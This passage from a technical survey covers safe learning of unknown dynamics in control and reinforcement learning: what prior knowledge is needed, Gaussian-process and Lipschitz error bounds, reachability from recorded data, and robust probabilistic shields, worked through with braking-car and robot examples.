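The prior knowledge in the example was a list of two candidates for θ. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) generalises this list to the set of all dynamics that the designer considers possible. An experiment may start from a state only if every system in the set would stay safe from there. Each observation rules out some candidates, so the region of permitted starting states can grow but never shrink. If the designer rules out nothing at the outset, no experiment is permitted, because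 some system in the set would leave the safe region at once.

For linear systems, an algorithm can determine exactly whether safe learning is possible. The system is x' = Ax, where x is a list of n numbers and A is an unknown n × n matrix. The result assumes that linear inequalities describe both the safe region and the set of candidate matrices, and that measurements are exact. It also assumes that the experimenter can restart the system in any permitted state and needs it to stay safe for only one step after each restart. Under these assumptions, the algorithm either identifies A from at most n measurements or proves that no safe series of experiments can do so.

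In one example with two state variables, only one starting state is known to be safe at first. A measurement there shows that other states are safe, and a second measurement from one of these identifies the matrix. A plan that fixed all the experiments in advance would have failed, so the learner has to use each result to choose the next experiment. The least realistic assumption in this setting is that the learner can restart the system in a state it chooses. A laboratory can place a robot arm in a chosen position, but a car has to be driven to reach 20 m/s on a wet road.

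Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a learner that cannot restart. The linear quadratic regulator is a standard problem in control theory, in which the dynamics are linear and the cost adds up the squares of the state and the action. Their version has one state variable and one action:

x' = ax + bu + w

The constants a and b are unknown and w is noise. Bell-curve noise can exceed any limit, so they place bounds on the expected next position, ax + bu, instead of the actual one. If a and b could have any value, they point out, no first action would be safe for all of them. (Strictly, the difficulty starts one step later, because their system begins at zero, where doing nothing is harmless until the noise moves it.)

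Their guarantee therefore requires the learner to start with intervals that contain the true values of a and b, and with a safe controller. From any state within the bounds, and from states somewhat outside them that noise might produce, this controller must keep the expected next position inside the bounds by a margin of b/log T, where T is the number of steps. The learner must also know the distribution of the noise, which must have mean zero, variance one, a bounded density and tails no heavier than those of a bell curve.

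If the noise has a maximum size, narrow intervals for a and b suffice by themselves if they are narrow enough for the designer to construct the initial controller from them. Suppose the expected position must stay between −1 and 1 and the noise never exceeds 2. Then, by Schiffer and Janson's formula, ignoring a term that vanishes as T grows, it is enough to know that a and b both lie between 0.90 and 1.05. If the noise can reach 5, the intervals have to be about half as wide.

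This much knowledge is sufficient, but somewhat more than necessary. Schiffer and Janson call a set of candidate dynamics feasible if a single controller is safe with high probability for every candidate in it. No learner can be safe if the set is not feasible. Beyond feasibility, their assumptions require little more than that the designer knows such a controller. They write that, as far as they know, nobody had quantified exactly how much prior information safe learning needs.

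Once the learner has this information, and under further conditions on the controllers used for comparison, the total performance lost to learning grows roughly with √T, the same rate as without safety limits. This holds if the noise is large enough to carry the system regularly from one side of the safe region to the other. The controller then has to correct often near the edges, and these corrections reveal the dynamics without deliberate experiments.

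Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, ask for the least information that allows a system never to violate its limits at all. They write the dynamics as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where f is the drift, the movement of the state without any action, and g describes how an action changes that movement. They prove that if f is unknown, no controller that uses only the present state can guarantee zero violations, even if it knows g exactly. At the edge of the safe set, whatever the controller does, some drift would carry the system out. The proof needs only one state on the edge where the barrier function has a non-zero gradient.

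Adding recent history, however short, makes the guarantee possible. Two readings in quick succession give the state's current rate of change, which is the drift plus the effect of the last action. The controller only has to change the action enough to make the barrier function rise, which it can do without separating the drift from the action's effect.

The conditions for this result are strict:

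- The designer knows a smooth barrier function with a non-zero gradient, and the safe set is bounded.
- Both f and g change gradually with the state.
- The designer knows in which directions the actions push the state, and knows the strength of each push to within a fixed factor.
- The actions can push the state in every direction independently, and as hard as necessary.
- Time is continuous, measurements are exact, and there are no random disturbances.

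The stop-line car does not qualify, because its only action changes the speed directly but the distance only through the speed, and because it cannot brake as hard as necessary. The condition on directions supplies what was missing from the example with θ. Ray and colleagues justify the condition by the fact that a vehicle turns left when someone steers it left. In the example, the same kind of fact would give the sign of θ, and the learner would have nothing left to learn.

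### Starting without a model or a safe controller

Many methods start with a controller the designer knows is safe. Capone and colleagues try to do without one, and without a prior model. They also address a problem with barrier filters that use a learned model. Such a filter has to subtract the model's uncertainty from its predicted dh/dt. If the uncertainty is large, no available action passes the test, and the safety certificate is infeasible.

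When this happens, their algorithm adds the uncertainty instead of subtracting it, and takes the action that would be safest under the most favourable reading of the data. If the action works, the system moves away from danger or approaches it slowly enough. If not, the resulting measurement reduces the uncertainty, and the algorithm tries again. Capone and colleagues prove that, with high probability, some action passes the ordinary test before the system reaches the edge of the safe set. They describe their method as the first, to their knowledge, to guarantee safety through online learning with neither a prior model nor a safe backup controller.

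Other assumptions take the place of both:

- The designer knows a barrier function that is valid for the true system with room to spare, so that in every state some action satisfies the condition by a fixed margin.
- The designer knows the highest speed at which the state can change under any action.
- The unknown part of the dynamics is smooth enough for a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values together with their uncertainty, to bound its error.
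- The noise in the measurements follows a bell curve.
- The system starts strictly inside the safe set, and the controller can measure and update fast enough to collect a required number of data points before the state could reach the edge.

So the method assumes a safe starting state, but not a safe controller. Its most demanding requirement is the barrier function h. For the stop line, the designer derived h from the dynamics, but here h must be valid for dynamics that nobody has yet identified. In the simulated cruise control, h is the gap to the car ahead minus 1.8 times the speed. This formula doesn't include braking strength, but it is a valid barrier function only if the brakes are strong enough.

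The measurement rate matters almost as much. The number of data points in the theorem can be very conservative, so Capone and colleagues instead chose a rate of 100,000 measurements per simulated second. The certificate became feasible after about six seconds for the car and two for the quadrotor, and neither left its safe set. At lower rates the method sometimes failed, although less often than random experiments did.

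Fast measurement also explains why this result does not contradict the example with θ. The learner at 0.6 could not recover because it could not correct a wrong guess for a whole step, in which the state doubles. If it could act a hundred times during each step, a wrong guess at full strength would move the state only to about 0.62 before the sign of θ became clear, and the learner could then reverse its action. A limit on how far the system can move between two measurements is itself prior knowledge about the dynamics.

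### What methods assume in place of full knowledge

Most published methods combine a few standard substitutes for a complete model. One is a safe starting region. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (2023) assumes that the designer knows a set of safe controller settings. For a robot arm that has to reach a target without a collision, these could be settings that barely move it. *Safe Learning MPC with Limited Model Knowledge and Data* (2020) aims to assume as little as possible, but still requires a safe first action. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) starts from a region that is safe under all the dynamics still considered possible, and enlarges it as data rule out some of those dynamics.

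To get beyond the starting region, the learner has to draw conclusions about states it has not visited, which requires a bound on how fast the dynamics vary from state to state. Dynamics with such a bound are called Lipschitz continuous. Suppose a car has measured braking of 6 m/s² at a speed of 10 m/s. That measurement alone is not enough to predict braking at 20 m/s. If the designer also knows that the braking limit changes by at most 0.1 m/s² for each m/s of speed, the limit is at least 5 m/s² at every speed up to 20 m/s, and the car can stop within 40 m. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) counts Lipschitz continuity among the restrictive assumptions behind existing guarantees. It is restrictive because real dynamics can change abruptly, as when grip falls by most of its value within a few centimetres at the edge of a patch of ice. Data can show that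 a bound is too low but cannot confirm that it is high enough, because the dynamics may change sharply between two measured points.

A bound on disturbances serves the same purpose for influences that the learner cannot predict. For a bus on a fixed route, the steepest hill on the map gives a bound on the push from gravity. Some guarantees weaken gradually when the bound is too low. Kiss and colleagues prove that if the effect of prediction errors is larger than their filter allows for, the system may leave the safe set but stays within a larger set that grows with the error.

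The remaining substitute is a backup controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) assumes an initial backup controller, an invariant set and smooth dynamics, but does not require a full model. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) falls back on a conservative policy when its learned model cannot rule out danger, and also uses that policy to guide exploration towards promising states. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that at least one policy meets the cost limit, with a margin, under every version of the dynamics that the prior model allows. The prior model can come from a simulator if the designer can bound the gap between the simulator and the real machine.

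A backup controller reduces the prior knowledge required to facts about one manoeuvre, but these are still facts about the dynamics. The stop-line car's backup was full braking, and guaranteeing that it would stop the car before the line from 33.3 m away would require already knowing that the road allows a deceleration of 6 m/s².

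## Learning the dynamics with error bounds

If a car starts from a cautious estimate of how hard it can brake, it can improve that estimate without risking crossing the stop line. Suppose the road is known only to allow a deceleration of 6 ± 2 m/s². The car has to plan for 4 m/s², so at 20 m/s it needs 50 m to stop. It brakes a few times on an empty stretch, and the measurements narrow the estimate to 6 ± 0.5 m/s². It can now plan for 5.5 m/s² and stop in 36.4 m. If the value were known to be exactly 6 m/s², it would need 33.3 m, so the tests removed 13.6 of the 16.7 m that the uncertainty had added.

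Many methods for learning dynamics safely work in a loop. The learner starts in a region where it already has a safe controller. It fits a model to the data collected so far and calculates a bound on the model's error. It then takes only actions that are safe under every version of the dynamics within that bound. The new data tighten the bound, so more states and actions become provably safe.

The loop can fail in two ways. If the error bound is too narrow, the true dynamics may lie outside it, which would void the guarantee. The learner also can't prove that anything new is safe if the bound is too wide, so it never explores beyond its initial safe region.

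### The Gaussian-process bound

The usual statistical model is a Gaussian process, and its error bound has the form

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x)

Here x is a state and action together, and f(x) is the true, unknown result, such as the next value of one state variable. The model predicts μ(x), with a standard deviation σ(x) that is small near measured points and larger further away. Multiplying σ(x) by the factor β gives a bound on the prediction error that holds, with a stated probability, at every x. A system with several state variables needs a bound for each.

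What counts as near depends on the kernel, a formula that the designer picks to express how closely the function's values at two points should agree. A common choice for two speeds v and w is

k(v, w) = exp(−(v − w)² / 2ℓ²)

This equals 1 when the speeds are the same and falls towards zero as their difference grows, at a rate set by the length-scale ℓ.

Suppose the car's braking limit may vary with speed, and the engineers choose ℓ = 10 m/s, an initial guess of 6 m/s² and an initial σ of 1 m/s². With β = 2, these choices give the same estimate as before, 6 ± 2 m/s², at every speed. The car then measures 6 m/s² at a speed of 10 m/s, with a sensor error of about 0.1 m/s². The bound shrinks to ± 0.2 m/s² at that speed, but only to ± 1.6 m/s² at 20 m/s. Next, the car brakes to a full stop from 15 m/s and measures 6 m/s² again at 15 and 5 m/s, which tightens the bound at 20 m/s to ± 0.65 m/s².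 The bound is at least as tight at all lower speeds, so the car can plan on braking at 5.35 m/s² and stop from 20 m/s within 37.4 m. The highest permitted speed at 37.4 m from the line has therefore risen from 17.3 to 20 m/s, although the car has never braked from more than 15 m/s.

The factor of 2 is a convention from statistics. In the barrier filter that Cheng and colleagues published in 2019, the program subtracts a number of standard deviations that the designer chooses from the predicted margin, and they give two as the number for 95% confidence. That is right for a single point chosen in advance. A controller passes through thousands of points, and a safety proof needs the bound to hold at all of them at once. For this, *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* uses a larger factor:

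β = B + √( ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(n/δ) )

Here n is the number of state variables, δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails somewhere, and s is the size of the noise. K is the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of measured points, and the term containing it grows with the amount of information in the data. B is an upper limit on the function's norm, which is larger when the function departs further or more sharply from the initial guess.

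For the car, an initial range of ± 2 corresponds to B = 2. With δ = 5% and the three readings, β is about 6 and the bound at 20 m/s is ± 1.95, barely narrower than the initial range. A reading at 20 m/s would reduce the bound there to about ± 0.6.

Berkenkamp and colleagues applied this approach in 2017 to stability, the property that a system settles back to a resting point after a disturbance. Cheng and colleagues used it to make their barrier filter work with an inaccurate initial model. In one of their two simulations, the initial model set a pendulum's mass and length 40% too high, but the pendulum never left the permitted range during training. In the other, a car in a line of five never came closer than 2 m to its neighbours, whereas the same learning algorithms without the filter caused collisions in almost every trial.

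### Unknown constants and adaptive barrier functions

A Gaussian process assumes little about the form of the equation, so it needs a lot of data. Engineers who trust the equation and lack only a constant need far less. In the stop-line example, that constant is the braking limit b, and they can measure it with one hard stop at any speed because it is the same at every speed.

An adaptive barrier function puts the current estimate of b into the formula for the margin, h = d − v²/(2b), and updates it as the car drives. The update can cause a violation. With an estimate of 6 m/s², a car 35 m from the line at 20 m/s has a margin of 1.7 m. If the next measurement lowers the estimate to 5 m/s², the margin becomes −5 m, and it is too late to stop before the line.

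The designer can prevent this by using the lowest value of b that the data still allow instead of the best estimate. Measurements can only raise this lower bound, so an update never reduces the margin. When the bound rises from 4 to 5.5 m/s², as in the opening example, the margin for a car 50 m from the line at 20 m/s grows from zero to 13.6 m. This guarantee requires b to be constant. If the brakes fade as they heat up, values that earlier stops ruled out become possible again.

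### Reachable sets computed from recorded data

Some methods do not use a statistical model. Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, compute reachable sets directly from recorded motion. They assume that the noise stays within known limits and that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous with constant L, which means that nearby states and actions have similar results.

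For each step of a planned manoeuvre, their algorithm fits a linear model to the recordings. It enlarges the predicted set of states by the model's largest errors on those recordings and by the noise. It also adds Lδ/2 in each direction to cover the gaps between recorded points, where δ is the size of the largest gap. The robot carries out the plan only if none of the resulting sets touches an obstacle and the plan ends with the robot stopped. Otherwise the algorithm adjusts the plan, and if it finds no safe version in time, the robot continues with the previous plan, which also ends in a stop.

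The recordings for each robot covered 500 time steps of random movement in an empty space. The method had no collisions in simulations of a small wheeled robot, a quadrotor, a point mass and a six-rotor drone in wind. The same learning algorithm without the safety layer had collision rates of 48%, 59%, 11% and 63%, respectively. The calculations took 30 to 72 milliseconds on average, fast enough for ten decisions a second.

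The proof needs values of L and δ that hold everywhere, but Selim and colleagues estimate L from the same recordings. For the point mass, the result of a step depends on two velocities and two accelerations. Spread over these four dimensions, 500 points give fewer than five values in each, so the dynamics could change sharply between points without this appearing in the data. They found 500 steps sufficient in practice and leave open how many a proof would require. They also recorded the drone's data in wind and did not update them in flight, so the guarantee would not cover a change in the weather.

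### Recovery-based shielding, step by step

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* joins a Gaussian process to a backup controller. The backup controller steers towards a resting point and keeps the system inside an invariant set around it. Before each action, the shield does the following:

1. It treats the measured state as a small cloud of possible states, to allow for sensor noise.
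2. It predicts where the cloud goes if the learned policy acts once and the backup controller takes over for the next N steps.
3. It draws an ellipsoid around the cloud at each step, wide enough to leave out only a tiny share of the possible states.
4. It checks that every ellipsoid lies within the safe set and that the ellipsoids end up inside the invariant set.
5. If both checks succeed, the policy's action goes ahead. If either fails, the backup controller acts instead.

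The second step is approximate. Once the state is uncertain, the exact prediction no longer follows a bell curve and has no closed form, so the algorithm replaces it at each predicted step with a bell curve of the same mean and spread. In the paper's statistical tests, the bell curve fitted well for a cart that balances a pole, but it failed on most of the later predicted steps in the obstacle-avoidance tasks.

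The ellipsoids are also less conservative than they appear. For a tolerance of one in 100,000, the rule gives a radius of 4.3 standard deviations, which is correct for a single variable. With four state variables, an ellipsoid of that radius leaves out about one state in 900. Many of those states are still safe, but the ellipsoid as a whole does not meet the stated tolerance.

The first of the paper's two theorems uses the same induction as the one for backup controllers. If the system starts in the invariant set, and the chance of an unrecoverable step at time t is at most εₜ, then the chance of any violation during the run is at most the sum of the εₜ. A run of 1,000 steps with εₜ = 0.0001 is therefore safe with a probability of at least 90%. The second theorem justifies the ellipsoid test when the dynamics are smooth, the Gaussian process's error bound holds, and the predictions are close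 enough to a bell curve.

Both theorems assume a backup controller and its invariant set are given, and learning the dynamics does not supply either. For the most complex test, a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the researchers derived the backup controller from the simulator's dynamics. An engineer with a real robot of unknown dynamics would need another way to get a backup controller.

The experiments covered ten simulated tasks with five runs each. At the end of training, the shielded policy had no violations in any run. It had some early in training, when protection is most needed, because the Gaussian process had too little data for its error bound to hold. The theorem does not apply to that period.

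The shield also reduced performance. In a task where the cart had to reach a target speed without dropping the pole, the shielded policy scored 31. A shield given the exact, noise-free dynamics scored 65, and a method that only limits expected cost scored 152 but was unsafe 2% of the time. On the hopping robot, the shield overrode the policy at every step. The robot stood safely for the full 1,000 steps but never hopped, because the provably safe region around its resting point was too small for the learned policy to act.

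### Proving that the learner explores enough

A learner that takes only provably safe actions may never leave its starting region, so some researchers also prove that it will learn what it safely can. In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) begin with an easier problem, where the robot's dynamics are known but the dangerous places are not. A Gaussian process gives a lower and an upper bound on the safety margin at each place. The robot may go wherever the lower bound is positive, if it can also return safely to a region it already knows. Within this area, it takes a measurement wherever the bounds differ by at least a chosen tolerance ε.

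Prajapat and colleagues prove that the robot runs out of such places after at most n measurements, where n is the largest number that satisfies

n ≤ Cβ²γ/ε²

C depends on the noise, and γ is the most information that n measurements could provide. For common kernels, β²γ grows more slowly than n, so the limit is finite. Halving the tolerance raises the limit at least fourfold. Earlier proofs required the robot to visit the most uncertain place each time, even if that meant crossing the whole map. This proof requires only that each place it visits be sufficiently uncertain.

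When the dynamics are unknown too, the robot might not reach the place where it needs to measure. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) solves this with the algorithm SageDynX. It looks for a plan that is safe under every model within the error bound and that reaches an uncertain state under at least one of them. If the robot reaches that state, it takes the measurement there. If it ends up somewhere else, the model that predicted it would get there must have been wrong somewhere along the way, so the data from the journey are also informative.

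The algorithm stops exploring when the best reward it can guarantee is close to the best reward that any remaining model would allow. Until then, it always keeps a safe route back to the known region, but it does not have to return there between experiments. This matters for a car or a drone, which cannot be reset to its starting point after every trial.

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the system never violates its limits and the algorithm finishes in finite time with a nearly optimal policy. The one unavoidable exception is that the learner will not discover safe behaviour that it can reach only through unsafe behaviour. For example, a robot on one ledge cannot safely learn about another across a gap. The designer must supply the starting region, a controller that keeps the system there under every candidate model, a limit on the noise, and the value of B.

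In simulated car racing and drone flight, the performance gap between SageDynX and a controller with perfect knowledge was about a tenth of the gap for two alternatives. One alternative did no learning, and the other explored for 500 or 1,000 steps before pursuing the task. The car's state had four variables and the drone's had six. Planning one sequence of actions for the car took 32 milliseconds on average.

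### Checking a finite set of models

Infinitely many models fit within an error bound, so a computer cannot test a policy against all of them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* draws a limited number of models at random from the Gaussian process and requires the policy to stay within its cost limit in each one. As data arrive, the algorithm trims the sampled models to fit within the current error bound. The argument is that, with enough samples, at least one will be close to the true dynamics, so a policy that is safe in all of them is safe in reality. The algorithm lowers the cost limit by a margin to cover the remaining difference between that model and the true dynamics.

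The number of samples that the proof requires is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where φ is a positive term that grows as the required closeness increases. Even without φ, a system with four state variables and B = 2 needs nearly 9,000 models for 95% confidence. With seven variables the number is about 3.6 million. The experiments with Gaussian processes used 30.

The safety margin is also hard to keep small, because it grows with the square of the run's length. For a run of 100 steps with four state variables, noise of 0.1 and a cost of at most 1 per step, keeping the margin down to 1 requires one of the samples to match the true dynamics to within 0.000005. The paper describes its sample count as a conservative worst case and reports that far fewer models were enough in practice. In two simulated swing-up tasks, with a pendulum and with a pole on a cart, the 30-model version stayed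 within its limits in all five runs, while a version that checked only the average prediction did not.

The same work includes a hardware test in which a remote-controlled race car had to drive around a pile of tyres to a target. The controller acted 60 times a second. The researchers first recorded 25,000 steps, about seven minutes of driving, with a safe but mediocre policy and trained five neural networks on this data to predict the car's motion. The car then learned for 75 runs, and the researchers repeated the experiment three times.

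The cost was the energy lost in collisions, and the limit allowed light contact with the tyres. The average cost stayed within the limit throughout, and the driving improved. A version that averaged the networks' estimates had higher costs. The theorems do not apply to neural networks, so the result is evidence that checking several models helps, but it comes with no guarantee.

### Computing time and the number of state variables

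The race car needed neural networks because Gaussian processes become slow with a lot of data. Computing time for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by keeping only about the last 1,000 measurements. Other methods summarise the data with a smaller set of representative points, but this adds an approximation that the error bound does not automatically include.

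Predicting many steps ahead adds to the computing time. In recovery-based shielding, with four state variables and 1,000 measurements, a single safety check took 0.75 seconds for five steps and 6.5 seconds for 100. Simulating 5,000 random trajectories instead took 116 seconds for 100 steps. A robot that acts ten times a second has 0.1 seconds to do all the computation for each action. The researchers suggest that the method may become impractical above about 20 state variables.

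Faster computers would not remove the need for data. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* proves that, for the kernel in the braking example, the number of measurements any algorithm needs in the worst case grows at least as fast as

(s²/ε²) · (ln(B/ε))^(n/2)

If B is 100 times the tolerance ε, the second factor is 21 for four state variables, 98 for six and about 9,500 for twelve, the usual number for a drone's full motion. The growth is much steeper for kernels that allow rougher functions. The result assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics except their smoothness, so any known physics built into the model leaves less to learn.

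### The smoothness bound that data cannot confirm

The Gaussian-process guarantees depend on B, and both SageDynX and the sampling-based method assume that the designer knows it. B cannot be determined from measurements. Suppose the car's three readings, at 5, 10 and 15 m/s, are all 6 m/s². Braking of 6 m/s² at every speed fits them perfectly and has a norm of zero, measured from the initial guess. A function that drops to 3 m/s² at 20 m/s, as braking can when the tyres start to ride up on standing water, fits the readings equally well but has a norm of at least 14 with the same kernel.

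As with a Lipschitz constant, further readings can show that B is too small but never that it is large enough. With B = 2, the theorem excludes the wet road by assumption, while B = 14 widens the initial estimate to 6 ± 14 m/s², so the car is not guaranteed any braking.

The choice of kernel raises the same problem. If the engineers double the length-scale to 20 m/s, the first reading at 10 m/s narrows the bound at 20 m/s to ± 1.0 instead of ± 1.6, even though the evidence is the same. Programs often fit the length-scale to the data, as recovery-based shielding does. A few smooth readings then lead to a long length-scale and a narrow bound, even at speeds where the car has never braked. A value of B chosen for one kernel also has no meaning for another, because the norm depends on the kernel.

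Cheng and colleagues let the designer choose the factor, recovery-based shielding takes it from a normal distribution table, and the sampling-based method checked 30 models. None of these choices is based on a known value of B. The good safety records in the experiments therefore support the methods on the tasks tested, but they do not test the theorems.

A Lipschitz constant can replace B. The appendix on recovery-based shielding mentions it as an alternative basis for the error bound, and Selim and colleagues use it directly. Because the constant has units, an engineer can check it against other knowledge. For example, a drop from 6 to 3 m/s² between 15 and 20 m/s is a change of 0.6 m/s² for each m/s of speed, and a tyre manufacturer can say whether that is plausible.

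A Lipschitz bound also remains more useful when the designer chooses a cautious value. If we ignore sensor noise, the three readings and a limit of 0.6 are enough to prove that the car can brake at 3 m/s² or more at every speed up to 20 m/s. It can then plan to stop within 66.7 m, even on the wet road. However, the bound widens in proportion to the distance from the nearest reading, so it needs closely spaced data in every dimension.

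The proofs for SageDynX apply to any model with an error bound that holds with high probability and shrinks fast enough as data accumulate. The model does not have to be a Gaussian process.

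## Guarantees from sampled transitions and prediction errors

A Gaussian process needs a smoothness bound because it makes predictions for speeds at which the car has never braked. Some methods don't need this bound. A learner can count how often each action in each state leads to each next state, then use the counts to calculate a range for every unknown transition probability. It can also use conformal prediction, which bounds a model's next prediction error based on its past errors.

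### From counts to ranges

Suppose a warehouse robot drives along a raised walkway, which its software divides into a finite number of positions. At one position near the edge, the robot has tried to drive forward 1,000 times and has slipped sideways on 20 of those tries. The point estimate of the slip probability, the single value that best fits the data, is 2%. The true probability may be higher, and a guarantee has to allow for that.

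Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that such an estimate is wrong by ε or more after N independent samples:

P(|estimate − true probability| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for N gives

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An error of at most 0.01 with 99.9% confidence therefore takes ln(2,000)/0.0002, or about 38,000, samples of one state-action pair. Halving the error takes four times as many, while raising the confidence to 99.9999% with the error still at 0.01 takes only about 73,000.

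An error of 0.01 is too large to be useful for rare events. If the robot falls once in 10,000 attempts, the error is a hundred times the probability. Reducing it to 0.0001 with Hoeffding's formula would take 380 million samples, because the formula applies the same margin to every probability. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which come from the exact distribution of the counts and are much narrower near zero. For 20 slips in 1,000 attempts, the interval at 99% confidence is about 1% to 3.5%, compared with 0 to 7.1% from Hoeffding. If the robot never slips in 38,000 attempts, the upper limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.02%, compared with 1% from Hoeffding.

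No number of attempts can prove that a transition is impossible. The usual remedy is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, p_min. Suppose p_min is 5%, and the lower limits on the probabilities of the next states seen so far add up to 96%. An unseen next state could then have a probability of at most 4%, which is below p_min, so the learner can rule it out. But the assumption also excludes any event with a probability below 5%, and many accidents are rarer than that.

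Large state spaces require many more samples. One test problem in the same paper is a grid of 225 cells with five actions, which gives 1,125 state-action pairs and up to 253,125 transitions. For all the ranges to hold together with 95% confidence, each can have only about a one in five million chance of failing. By Hoeffding's formula, limiting the error to 0.01 then takes about 81,000 samples per pair, or 91 million in total. The total is this large mainly because of the number of pairs rather than the stricter confidence required for each range.

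With 100 values each for distance and speed and ten possible accelerations, the stop-line problem has 100,000 state-action pairs. Even at 38,000 samples per pair, a real car that records ten transitions a second would need 12 years of driving. A Gaussian process can use a test at 15 m/s to narrow its estimate at 16 m/s, but a method that only counts transitions needs new samples at every speed.

### A game against an adversary who picks the probabilities

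A robust MDP is a Markov decision process that has a range for each transition probability instead of an exact value. It is a game in which the controller chooses actions and an adversary chooses probabilities within the ranges. The next state is then drawn at random from those probabilities, whereas in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability the adversary chooses the disturbance directly.

The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues starts from a worst-case bound β(s) on the probability of ever reaching a bad state from state s:

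β(s) = 1 if s is bad; otherwise
β(s) = min over actions of max over allowed probabilities of the expected β at the next state

A computer repeats this calculation over all states until the values converge. If the safety rule concerns a sequence of events, each state also includes the state of an automaton, as in a basic shield.

Suppose a slip on the walkway leaves the robot on a ledge, where it falls with a probability of up to 20% even if it takes the best action. The slip probability is at most 3.5%, so driving forward carries a worst-case risk of 3.5% × 20% = 0.7%. A detour carries no risk but takes longer.

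The designer limits the risk of a violation over the whole run, say to 1%, and the shield carries this limit from step to step as a violation budget. With each action, the policy also assigns a budget to every possible next state. Each budget must be at least β for that state, so that a sufficiently safe continuation exists. The average of these budgets under the worst-case probabilities in the ranges must not exceed the current budget.

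If the robot drives forward, the ledge requires a budget of 20%, which uses 0.7 of the available 1 percentage point. The remaining 0.3 points give the robot a budget of about 0.31% to continue with if it does not slip. If it slips, it continues with the 20% budget, which is only enough for the safest action on the ledge.

With a budget of 0.5%, always driving forward would be too risky, but the shield allows the policy to drive forward with probability 5/7 and take the detour with probability 2/7. The worst-case risk is then exactly 0.5%.

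Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this shield is sound, meaning that every policy that obeys it stays within the risk limit for all probabilities in the ranges. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, the policy is also safe in the real system, both during and after training. They also prove that the shield is optimal, meaning that it allows every policy that is safe for all probabilities in the ranges. Optimality requires an exact β, but an approximate β gives a nearly optimal shield.

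The optimality is relative to the ranges. If the true probability of slipping is 2% and the true probability of then falling from the ledge is 10%, driving forward has a true risk of 0.2%. The shield still restricts driving forward under a budget of 0.5%, because the data do not yet rule out a risk of 0.7%.

### What happened with point estimates

The experiments covered six variants of three simulated problems: a media-streaming buffer, a grid with bombs, and the game Pacman. The researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples of each state-action pair from a simulator. They built robust shields with 95% overall confidence and compared them with ordinary probabilistic shields that treated the point estimates as exact.

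With small and moderate samples, the shields built on point estimates often failed to meet the required safety probability, even though their policies frequently earned high rewards. A point estimate is about as likely to be too low as too high, and a reward-maximizing policy will use the actions whose risk the shield underestimates.

The robust shields met the requirement whenever the researchers could build one. In a version of Pacman with slippery floors, they could not build a shield from small samples, because the probability ranges were so wide that no policy could satisfy the limit in the worst case. With more data, rewards rose towards those achieved with a shield built from the true probabilities.

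The evaluations were too small to confirm low failure rates. Each used 15 episodes and three random seeds, and even 45 episodes without a violation would be consistent with a violation rate of 6%, which is above the 5% limit in ordinary Pacman.

Sampling is the larger obstacle outside a simulator. The method needs data on every action in every state that matters for safety, including dangerous ones. The researchers reduced the number of states by leaving out details irrelevant to safety. For instance, ignoring the coins in Pacman removes up to 2²⁸ coin combinations for each arrangement of Pacman and the ghost, leaving 4,624 states. At 20,000 samples per state-action pair, the method still needs about 92 million samples for each available action. The guarantee covers only the simulator if the samples come from one.

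### RECREG

The recovery-based shield in the previous section needed the designer to supply a backup controller. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead learns a backup policy that minimises the probability of a violation, alongside a task policy that maximises reward. As in the earlier method, the shield allows an action only if taking it once and then following the backup policy keeps the risk of a violation within that step's limit.

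The model-based version estimates the transition probabilities from counts and uses them to look H steps ahead. Errors accumulate over this horizon, because an error of α in each estimated distribution can become an error of αH after H steps. To keep the total error within ε′, Goodall and Belardinelli require a number of visits to every state-action pair that grows in proportion to

(H/ε′)² · |S| · ln(|S||A|/δ)

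where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. After that many visits, the shield keeps each step within its risk limit with high probability. With 100 states, four actions, a horizon of ten steps, an error of 0.01 and 99.9% confidence, the formula in their proof requires about 164 million visits per pair.

The theorem also requires that the backup policy is already safe enough from every starting state, and that any action that is too risky in the long run is recognisable as too risky within H steps. The second condition is reasonable for a car that can no longer stop in time, because it will soon crash. It is less reasonable for slow damage, such as a brake that overheats over many kilometres.

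The researchers tested the method on nine small simulated tasks. The model-based version's average safety probability met the target in five tasks and fell short by at most 0.6 percentage points in three. In the remaining task, it was 96.7% against a target of 99%. The researchers attribute most of the shortfalls to difficulties with estimation or exploration in larger state spaces.

In a small Pacman game, the model-based version was safe in 98.4% of episodes but scored only 0.06 because it was cautious. A version that knew the true probabilities was safe in 99.7% of episodes and scored 0.995.

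For problems with image inputs, Goodall and Belardinelli replace the counts with DreamerV3, a neural network that learns to predict what happens next. Their shield simulates 512 possible futures, each 30 or 50 steps long, and blocks the action if more than 1% contain a violation. In a simulated driving task, the shield reduced the violation rate from 8.4% to 0.4%, but the average reward also fell, from 17.4 to 7.6. In the submarine game Seaquest, where the rule was to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, the violation rate fell from 0.18% to 0.025% and the average score rose slightly.

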